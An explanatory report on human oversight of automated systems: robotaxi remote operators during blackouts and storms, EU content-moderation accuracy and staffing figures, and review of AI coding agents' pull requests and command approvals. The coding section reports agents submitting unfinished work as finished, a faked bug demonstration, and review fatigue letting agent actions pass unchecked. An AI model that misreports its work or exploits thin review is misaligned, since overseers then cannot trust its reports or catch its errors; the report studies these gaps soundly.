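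Things went much better when a hailstorm hit Beijing in September 2025. Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves, and a remote operator told Wong that she then spent several hours checking that each one had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. Staffing limited how soon passengers got a call, but the calls could wait because the cars were already at the roadside. This account comes from one employee and doesn't include the number of cars, so we can't tell from it how Pony.ai would cope with a storm over its whole fleet.

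Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in November 2026 for a different reason. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11 because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three had driven into the same closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a car seemed to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

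The DMV's complaint was about how the cars drove, not staffing. A larger remote team can't correct a car that enters a closed lane without asking for help. The failures were still correlated, because cars with identical software make the same silent error, and the operator may have to withdraw all of them until it has a fix.

### Preparing for a surge

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Keeping them always on duty would be expensive. In the worked example, staffing 67 seats instead of 13 would require about 280 employees instead of 55, and they would be busy only 12% of the time. On-call staff would be cheaper. If 54 joined the original 13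 after 20 minutes, they would clear the queue in 31 minutes instead of 77. But they would have to be trained agents who regularly do the work, and a stopped vehicle could block an ambulance during the 20 minutes before they joined.

Pooling staff across cities helps in a local emergency, but it helps less if the operator also cuts staff. Ten fleets of 1,000 cars need 97 people in a shared center, compared with 130 in separate ones. If every car in one city asks for help within ten minutes, the other nine cities still keep about 75 people busy, leaving 22 who need 45 minutes to handle the emergency. If the operator had pooled its staff but kept all 130, 55 would be free and could finish in 18 minutes. An operator would therefore want the extra 33 people in a blackout, even though pooling makes them unnecessary on an ordinary day. Pooling also doesn't help with a software fault or server failure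 that affects every city at once.

Safe stopping makes delays less dangerous without shortening the queue. In Beijing it allowed urgent requests to wait, whereas in San Francisco and Wuhan cars waited in the road. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not qualify as fully driverless within its operating area. The draft of China's national safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. China released the mandatory standard in August, effective July 1, 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

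An operator can also send one instruction to many cars, replacing a thousand reviews with one decision. Waymo's blackout marking works this way. California's 2026 rules let emergency officials order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. Sending one instruction saves the most labor of all the options, but if the instruction is wrong, every car that receives it will make the same mistake.

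Withdrawing service stops new trips from adding to the queue. Koopman says it works best early, because cars have to cross the same dark intersections to return to their depots. Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge began. An early withdrawal will sometimes prove unnecessary, and it removes taxis when trains may have stopped as well. The harm will grow if cities come to depend on driverless cars.

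Two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, wrote a paper urging officials to check in advance that companies could meet their emergency obligations, Smart Cities Dive reports. Koopman and Cummings would add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A useful test would be to have every car in a city request help within the same ten minutes and measure how long the last one waits. Regulators should then repeat the test with the phone network switched off, since Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals and the cars' connections at the same time. Remote staff and group instructions couldn't reach the cars then, so the result would depend on where the cars stopped.

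## How many people check automated content moderation?

Social media platforms have a lot of freedom to choose how many people check their software, because users can't easily tell when there are too few moderators. The software keeps removing some posts and leaving others up, and users can't see that anything is waiting for review. By contrast, other drivers notice when a driverless car stops because it can't get help.

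The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of those choices public. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on what they take down, how often their automated systems are wrong and which languages their moderators speak. Each company used its own format until a common template took effect in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The first reports to use the template came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025.

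### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three main ways that software checks posts on Facebook. Rate limits stop accounts that post too fast, which are often bots. Matching tools find copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule, and then remove it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. Software also picks posts for human moderators to review, starting with those that could do the most harm, are spreading fastest or are most likely to break a rule.

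The share of moderation decisions that software makes alone depends on the type of content. Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Spam made up nearly half of the removals, so the 81% mostly reflects the amount of spam. Software can recognize a known spam link without understanding it, but whether a threat is a joke may depend on who is talking to whom.

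People can also report posts they think are illegal. Facebook received about 654,000 of these notices in the same six months and took action on fewer than a fifth. Meta says people review all of them except duplicates, which get the same decision as the original. National regulators appoint trusted flaggers, expert organizations whose notices get priority. Trusted flaggers sent about 795 notices a month to the eight largest social media platforms in late 2025, while ordinary users reported more than 400,000 items a month, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government analysis by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

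A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the platform. Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. It doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise, or require anyone to read each complaint from the beginning. Meta decides half of its complaints within 54 minutes. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

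### Precision and recall

Moderation software can make two kinds of mistake: removing a post that follows the rules, or leaving up one that breaks them. Engineers use a separate measure for each:

precision = correct removals ÷ all removals

recall = correct removals ÷ all posts that break the rules

Suppose software removes 100 posts, 95 of them correctly, and leaves up another 100 that break the rules. Its precision is 95%, and its recall is 95 ÷ 195, or 49%. The 100 missed posts don't affect precision, and the five wrongful removals don't affect recall. A platform can usually raise precision by requiring a higher confidence score before the software removes a post, but recall then falls unless people review the rest.

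Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can hide both wrongful removals and missed violations when nearly all posts are harmless. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited eight platforms' first reports on the new template. In an extreme example, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall for user content. If the three figures describe the same posts, about 10,800 posts in every million broke the rules and the software caught 16 of them. Software that removed nothing would have been about as accurate. The recall seems implausibly low, so YouTube may have counted in an unusual way.

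### What six platforms reported

This table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their rules in the EU in the second half of 2025. These include removing content, hiding posts and suspending accounts. YouTube's row excludes advertisements.

| Platform | Actions | Automated share | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | EU languages moderators speak (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
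| TikTok | 259 million | 94% of removals | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 22 |
| Facebook | 172 million | 81% of content removals (first half of 2025) | 100% | 96% | 52% | 23 |
| Instagram | 56 million | no comparable figure | 100% | 97% | 73% | 23 |
| YouTube | 30 million | no comparable figure | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 23 |
| X | 21 million | no comparable figure | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 9 |
| Snapchat | 20 million | no comparable figure | 84% | 94% | 95% | 13 |

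Social Media Today, citing TikTok's report, gives 112 million removals for the period, 93.8% of them automated. It quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct, which matches the precision in the data files that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The 112 million removals are also consistent with the 259 million actions, because more than half of TikTok's actions limit who can see a post instead of removing it.

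Platforms must also log individual moderation decisions in a public database, including whether each was automated, but the entries often don't match the platforms' reports. YouTube reported 30 million actions on user content and logged about 170,000. X reported 21 million and logged none of them. It marked nearly all the decisions it did log as manual, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but logged no decisions as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues advise against using the data for large comparisons without further checks.

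The accuracy figures are no easier to compare. Together, a platform's three figures determine what share of the posts in its test broke the rules. Call that share v, and write a, p and r for accuracy, precision and recall. The software missed v(1 − r) of the posts and wrongly acted on vr(1 − p)/p. Those two kinds of error must add up to 1 − a, so

v = (1 − a) ÷ [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

The formula puts the share of test posts that broke the rules at about 1% for YouTube, at most 1% for Facebook, 75% for X and 96% for TikTok. Facebook seems to have tested its software on ordinary posts, nearly all of which are harmless. For Snapchat the formula gives 145%, which is impossible, so Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts.

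TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the automated share of its removals, so the company probably calculated it by dividing automated removals by all removals. If so, harmful videos that nobody found don't count as misses, and we can't use the figure to estimate how many there are.

Meta's precision figures may have a similar weakness. In the first half of 2025, Meta instead published an overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Subtracting it from 100% gives 95.9%, close to the 96% and 97% precision they reported for the next half-year. If Meta calculated precision from reversals, it counted every wrong removal that it never reversed as correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives lower worldwide precision for the first half of 2026, about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. The region and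 period differ, but an error rate of 8% or 9% is more than double the rate in the European reports.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on the two platforms in one quarter. This rate is lower than the error rate among removals because it also counts all the posts that Meta never touched. For 200 billion posts, it could mean up to 200 million wrong removals.

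### The hours it would take

TikTok's figures are complete enough to estimate the work of checking its automated moderation. In the second half of 2025, its software removed about 105 million items in the EU. At 97.6% precision, about 2.5 million of those removals were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. The true number could be higher, because TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. At that rate of 4.8%, about 5 million of the automated removals in the EU would have been wrong.

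Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and a moderator spends five hours a day on checks for 120 working days.

| What people check | Items in six months | Hours | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated removal | 105 million | 875,000 | 1,460 |
| Every complaint | 15.1 million | 126,000 | 210 |

The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that TikTok received 2.5 million complaints a month. These cover every type of decision, not only automated removals. Thirty seconds is also short for a complaint, since the moderator has to consider the user's objection as well as the post. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 840 people.

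TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU at the time, so checking every automated removal would have taken roughly 40% of them. That would be expensive but possible. Finding the harmful posts that the software left up is harder. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, which implies around 35 billion uploads in three months. Watching each for 30 seconds would take nearly a million moderators. No platform could check everything it leaves up, so platforms have to rely on software, users' reports and random samples.

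The same figures show roughly what moderators do now. People made only about 7 million of TikTok's removals in those six months, or 16 per moderator per working day. Complaints came to 34 per moderator per day. Moderators presumably spend most of their remaining time on posts they look at and leave up, which aren't included in a count of removals.

### What appeals miss

Checking only complaints takes less work because users find the possible errors. But many people who lose a post unfairly never complain, perhaps because they don't care enough or don't expect to win. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 2.25 million complaints about content removed from Facebook in the EU, fewer than one for every ten removals. It restored about 786,000 items after complaints.

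The success rate varied a lot by subject. Meta restored roughly 55 items for every 100 complaints about nudity removals, but only 12 for every 100 about hateful conduct. These rates are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. People who post hateful comments may be more willing to contest a correct decision, so the difference doesn't show that Meta's software is five times worse at judging nudity.

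In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). Such a process produces fewer complaints and gives moderators less information, which could make the software look more accurate than it is.

Complaints are least effective for finding harmful posts that a platform has left up, because someone must report the post and then contest the platform's refusal to remove it. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content in the same half-year and removed about one item for every ten complaints.

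Meta estimates how much harmful content remains by sampling to measure prevalence, which is roughly the share of content views that go to posts that break a rule. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, and Meta credits large language models with the drop. So greater automation can also catch more harmful content. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

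### Why dispute bodies overturn so many decisions

Outside reviewers disagree with the platforms far more often than one would expect from the platforms' own error rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,000 decisions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The center overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases where it could see the content.

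| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These percentages can exceed half even when platforms make few mistakes, if people dispute wrong decisions more often than right ones. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2.4% of the removals, or 24,000, are mistakes. If one in ten of the people wrongly affected goes to a dispute body, it receives 2,400 valid complaints. If one in 500 of the people whose posts were rightly removed also complains, it receives about 1,950 invalid ones. The body would then overturn 55% of the decisions it reviewed, although the platform was right 97.6% of the time. If people complained at different rates, the same 55% could come from a much more or much less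 accurate platform.

Organizations also choose what to submit, and experienced campaigners are likely to pick clear violations. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with them 68% of the time. In another batch, about racist abuse of footballers on Instagram, it overturned all 20 decisions it had reviewed.

The platforms also influence the results because they decide whether to send the content. In 72% of all its decisions, the center never received what it needed and ruled for the user by default. Counting those rulings as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but they are evidence only that the platform didn't cooperate. The 59% would be too low if platforms found it easier to send content when their decision was sound, and too high if they sent mainly doubtful cases.

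The disputes are still useful evidence of particular failures. The center reviewed more than 1,400 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up, and it decided that 70% broke the platform's own rules. Each of these is a silent error that remained uncorrected after at least one report. The platforms have followed only a handful of the center's decisions in the three campaign groups' cases, so most of the posts are still online.

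### Fewer moderators at TikTok

TikTok's reports allow the clearest comparison of staffing over time. Euronews (2024) reports that TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. The number had fallen to 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. By the first half of 2026 it was 3,738, which Social Media Today notes was 64 more than in the previous half-year. TikTok's EU users increased from 136 million to 189 million, so users per moderator rose from about 22,000 to 51,000.

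Part of the fall may come from the new template, which changed how platforms report their staff. But TikTok has also made cuts. In 2025 it moved to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin, who went on strike. Their union, ver.di, said TikTok would replace them with AI they had helped to train and with outside contractors.

Meta's staffing is harder to follow because contractors do much of the work. Meta says its safety and security team has around 40,000 people worldwide, but many of them don't review posts. In 2025 its contractor Telus laid off about 2,000 people in Barcelona after losing moderation work from Meta. Layoffs at one site don't show how many jobs disappeared overall, since a company can move the work elsewhere. Meta says it is deploying more advanced AI to make enforcement more accurate.

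TikTok's reported moderation accuracy fell as its staff shrank, but the reporting template also changed, so the drop may not mean that moderation got worse. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the next report, which used the new template, gives 91.8%. Removals rose from 27.8 million to 112 million between the same two reports, which is hard to explain by a change in users' behavior.

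TikTok had changed how it measured accuracy before. TikTok (2023) based its first accuracy figure, about 94%, on the outcome of appeals against automated removals. In its next report, TikTok counted a broader range of automated actions, and the figure was 98.6%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether losing moderators made the results better or worse. To find out, the same people would need to judge random samples of posts from before and after the cuts.

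### Small languages and new rules

Language limits how far a platform can pool its moderators. Meta's count for Facebook and Instagram includes 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers, many of whom also review posts from outside the EU. It also includes three Estonian speakers, two Latvian speakers and one Maltese speaker. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes at least four people, so urgent posts in those three languages must sometimes wait, or go to software or to someone relying on a translation.

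Better software therefore can't save much labor in Maltese or Latvian, because hardly any moderators work in those languages. X, LinkedIn and Pinterest have no moderators who speak Danish, another small language. TikTok reduced its Danish speakers from 27 in 2023 to 11, while Snapchat increased its own from 15 to 56. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati warns that the counts don't show how many hours anyone works, and that some platforms count a moderator once for every language they speak.

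A lack of moderators is most likely to go unnoticed in small languages. Only four of the eight platforms have moderators who speak Slovak. The Slovak group digiQ took cases to Appeals Centre Europe, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. It won 84% of the cases the center reviewed. The group chose the cases, so the 84% isn't an error rate for Slovak, but it shows that a few dedicated people could find many violations.

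Overturn rates are a poor guide to which languages need more people. Meta reversed 24.7% of its automated decisions on Facebook content in Maltese, the highest rate for any official EU language, but only 6.3% in Irish and 5.9% in Slovenian. Widely spoken languages such as Italian (23.1%) and Spanish (20.6%) were near the top. A low rate can mean that the software works well, or that few users complain and nobody on the staff can recognize its mistakes. Researchers can't tell which from the Commission's database because platforms don't have to record the language of a post. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) noted this gap in *Trading nuance for scale?*, their study of 439 million decisions.

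Changes to the rules can affect the workload more than changes to the software. In early 2025 Meta announced that it would moderate less, and the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% over the year. A cut that large would take more than half a nine of technical improvement, but Meta achieved it by changing its policies and how it enforced them.

Moderators also have to label new examples when a rule changes, because the software learns rules from people's decisions. Before Meta launches a new tool, people check a record of the decisions the tool would have made. After the launch, they audit random samples of decisions by the software and by other moderators.

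This work is small compared with reviewing every removal, but the platform's other measurements depend on it. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how much nudity Instagram users see rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work, which affected how they labeled the samples.

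## How much human review does AI-written code get?

Programmers reviewed each other's changes long before coding agents existed, so most software teams already have a step at which someone can stop a faulty change. Agents add to the number of changes awaiting review, and the reviewers usually have their own software to write. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large organizations were short of review time before agents began producing changes.

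### From task to production

A change starts with a task, such as a bug report or a request for a new feature. The agent reads the relevant code, edits files and runs tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as expected. If a test fails, the agent edits the code again. It then opens a pull request, a proposal that lists every line the change would add or remove. Reviewers comment on the proposal, request corrections, and approve or reject it. Someone then merges the change into the shared code, and the team releases it and monitors the software for crashes and complaints.

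A person can step in at almost any stage by narrowing the task, correcting the agent's plan, refusing a command, rejecting the pull request or undoing the change after release. Early corrections take less work, because once a change is part of the shared code, other programmers write code that depends on it and it becomes increasingly hard to undo.

Some defects get past every stage. Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's refund code and mishandles refunds for purchases made in the previous calendar year. If no test covers that case, the tests pass, and a reviewer reading twenty tidy lines may not think of it either. The code goes live in March and works for every customer until January, when people start returning purchases they made in December.

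An AI model can submit a finished pull request without having completed the task. Jarmak describes trials in which one model submitted work every time, but an independent check showed that it had solved the task only 44% of the time.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and no one repairs errors, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

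| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making a task ten times longer raises its failure rate about tenfold, so an agent must complete each step correctly 99.99% of the time to finish a 100-step task 99% of the time.

Agents can complete long tasks because they fix some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). In the 100-step example, fixing half of the mistakes raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Fixing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same gain as raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%.

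An agent can recover from an error only if it notices that something is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. One agent's task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer.

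These figures suggest that a person who reviews only the finished work often does so after the agent has built most of it on an early mistake. They don't measure how often agents recover, since a run in which an agent fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

Tests provide another chance to fix errors. Suppose the agent that succeeds 37% of the time tries again whenever a test fails, and the tests detect 90% of its failed attempts. Of every 100 attempts, 37 are correct and pass, and about six are wrong but still pass. The agent therefore ends up with a correct change 85% of the time, and the other 15% of changes contain only errors that the tests can't detect.

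That calculation is too generous because it assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails a task, more attempts only make it more likely that a wrong change will pass. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong change that passes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so is 65%.

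### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both horizons refer to the time a person would take, and the model itself usually takes much less.

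Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, and METR published the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors came at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

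The last column applies the compounding rule. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter than that, so compounding isn't the whole explanation. The agent also fails some short tasks, presumably because they need something it can't do.

The Opus 4.6 figures are rough. After METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had too few very long tasks for a more precise estimate.

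METR has since added longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. It doesn't give the success rate, but if models succeed at 50% of these week-long tasks, a reviewer would still get one failure for every success.

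A team that merges code without reading it would want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives about half a minute, but that is too far beyond the data to rely on. The work a team can safely leave unreviewed is still probably a small fraction of the headline length, though METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others.

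The lengths also seem to be much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with the horizons that AI companies measured on their own staff's tasks. By Naam's ratios, those are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a broader index of AI capabilities and METR did not measure it. But we should expect some gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could complete. If those made up nearly a fifth of short tasks, the horizon would be only minutes long however good the agent was.

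OpenAI's own results vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A reviewer at OpenAI would therefore do well to consider the type of task as well as its length.

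### Who reviewed 33,596 pull requests?

AIDev, a dataset first released in 2025, is the best public evidence on how much people review code written by AI agents. According to *VeeReview* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's shared store of code). Most studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars from users, a rough sign of popularity.

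*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of those pull requests had no recorded review. It then compared agents' pull requests with people's in the repositories where the dataset had both.

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
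|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones, and agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get some kind of review. The 61% is therefore not evidence that programmers let agents' code through more easily than their colleagues'. It is high because of the other repositories, where 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. In many of those repositories, one person may be running the agent and accepting its work, though the published figures don't show this.

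Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it. But a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) may read every line and merge the change without commenting, and someone who runs an agent can read its work before the pull request exists. The share that no one looked at must therefore be lower than 61%, but no one can tell by how much. The count can also overstate review, because it treats a comment that says only "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

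Human and agent pull requests differ more in what people write on them than in how often people take part. On human pull requests in the shared repositories, 94% of people's comments were direct review, and fewer than 2% were instructions to an AI agent. On agents' pull requests, the shares were 66% and 26%. The totals imply that where people took part, they left an average of 1.4 direct review comments on an agent's pull request and 2.4 on a person's. Part of this gap may be because agents' changes are smaller or simpler, which the study didn't control for. People can also read a change carefully before writing an instruction such as "fix the failing test".

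*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no human comments on only 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, all from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, which leaves 9,799 with at least one. Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 of the full 33,596, which should include nearly all the same pull requests. The choice of repositories can't explain that difference, so the two studies must count different things as human comments. Until someone reconciles them, the 61% is weaker evidence of what people read than of what projects record.

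The dataset is also dated, as agents have improved a great deal since 2025, and most of it comes from one agent. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote only 459. The comparison with human code covers a minority of the data, because *VeeReview* found no suitable human pull request in the same repository for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests it sampled. The dataset includes only public code. Many companies block a merge until a colleague approves it, so their records would show more review, though an approval doesn't show how carefully the colleague read the change.

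More recent work suggests that AI does a growing share of code review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

### Do reviewers find the defects?

Maintainers merged 6,774 of the agents' 11,048 closed pull requests and rejected the other 4,274, or 39%. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with defects, since maintainers also reject pull requests that duplicate other work or propose changes they don't want.

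Tests miss much of what maintainers object to. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, because of poor code quality and broken project conventions. Reviewers can see those problems by reading the code, but the refund bug isn't visible that way, so a reviewer can reject half of all changes for untidiness and still approve the one that contains it.

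To find hidden defects, a reviewer has to think about what the code doesn't handle, and agents make that harder in some ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, and found even simple problems hard to fix. When an agent writes a function, there may be nobody who knows which parts were difficult, as a programmer who had written it would.

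People keep using the developers' shortcuts because they save time and are usually right, but the shortcuts fail in the cases that most need a reviewer. An agent that misunderstands a task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding, so that its plan, code and tests all agree. Luu exposed the faked bug demonstration described earlier only because he tried to reproduce the bug himself, which takes much longer than reading a report.

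A count of rejected pull requests doesn't show what share of defects reviewers catch, because it leaves out the defects that nobody found. Researchers could measure that share by planting known defects in agents' changes, or by following merged changes for long enough to see what breaks.

### Approving commands as the agent works

Many coding agents also request permission while they work, such as before running a command, installing a package or deleting a file. Only this kind of review can stop an irreversible action, since a pull request comes too late to save a deleted database. But the requests constantly interrupt people, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

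Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. A developer who runs five agents, each requesting permission every five minutes, gets 60 requests an hour. Judging each one properly might take a minute, which would fill the whole hour. Glancing at each for ten seconds takes ten minutes. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the developer will approve harmless requests for about 17 hours, on average, before meeting it. (How well people stay alert under such conditions is the subject of the next section.)

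OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents work three days for every day a human researcher works. This ratio measures the agents' running time, not their output. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend an average of at most 20 minutes on each hour of agent work.

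Teams can cut the number of approval requests by restricting what agents can do. If an agent works in an isolated copy of the code with no access to live data, most of its mistakes are easy to undo and it can run commands freely. People then need to approve only actions that reach outside the copy. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based on evidence from that class, and always requiring approval for some actions. She also distinguishes a gate, which prevents an action, from a review that only records an objection, after which the agent may still be able to merge the change.

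### Six reviewers and 30 changes a day

Suppose a team has six developers who review code, and its agents produce 30 changes a day that each take 45 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 22.5 hours a day. If each developer can spare four hours a day, the team has 24 hours available, which looks like enough.

Review capacity is only just enough, so changes will queue. If they arrive at random during reviewing hours, Erlang's formula gives an average wait of 100 minutes before anyone starts reading, which is 40% of a day's reviewing time. An agent that finished its work in ten minutes may wait until the next day for a reply.

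Even a small increase in review time would overload the team. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If the 45 minutes was the team's average for human code, and time rises in proportion to rounds, each change takes about 50 minutes and a day's reviews take 25.2 hours. The backlog then grows by more than one change a day and reaches 28, nearly a full day's output, after a month of working days. In practice the reviewers would probably start reading faster long before that, which would clear the queue but cause them to miss defects.

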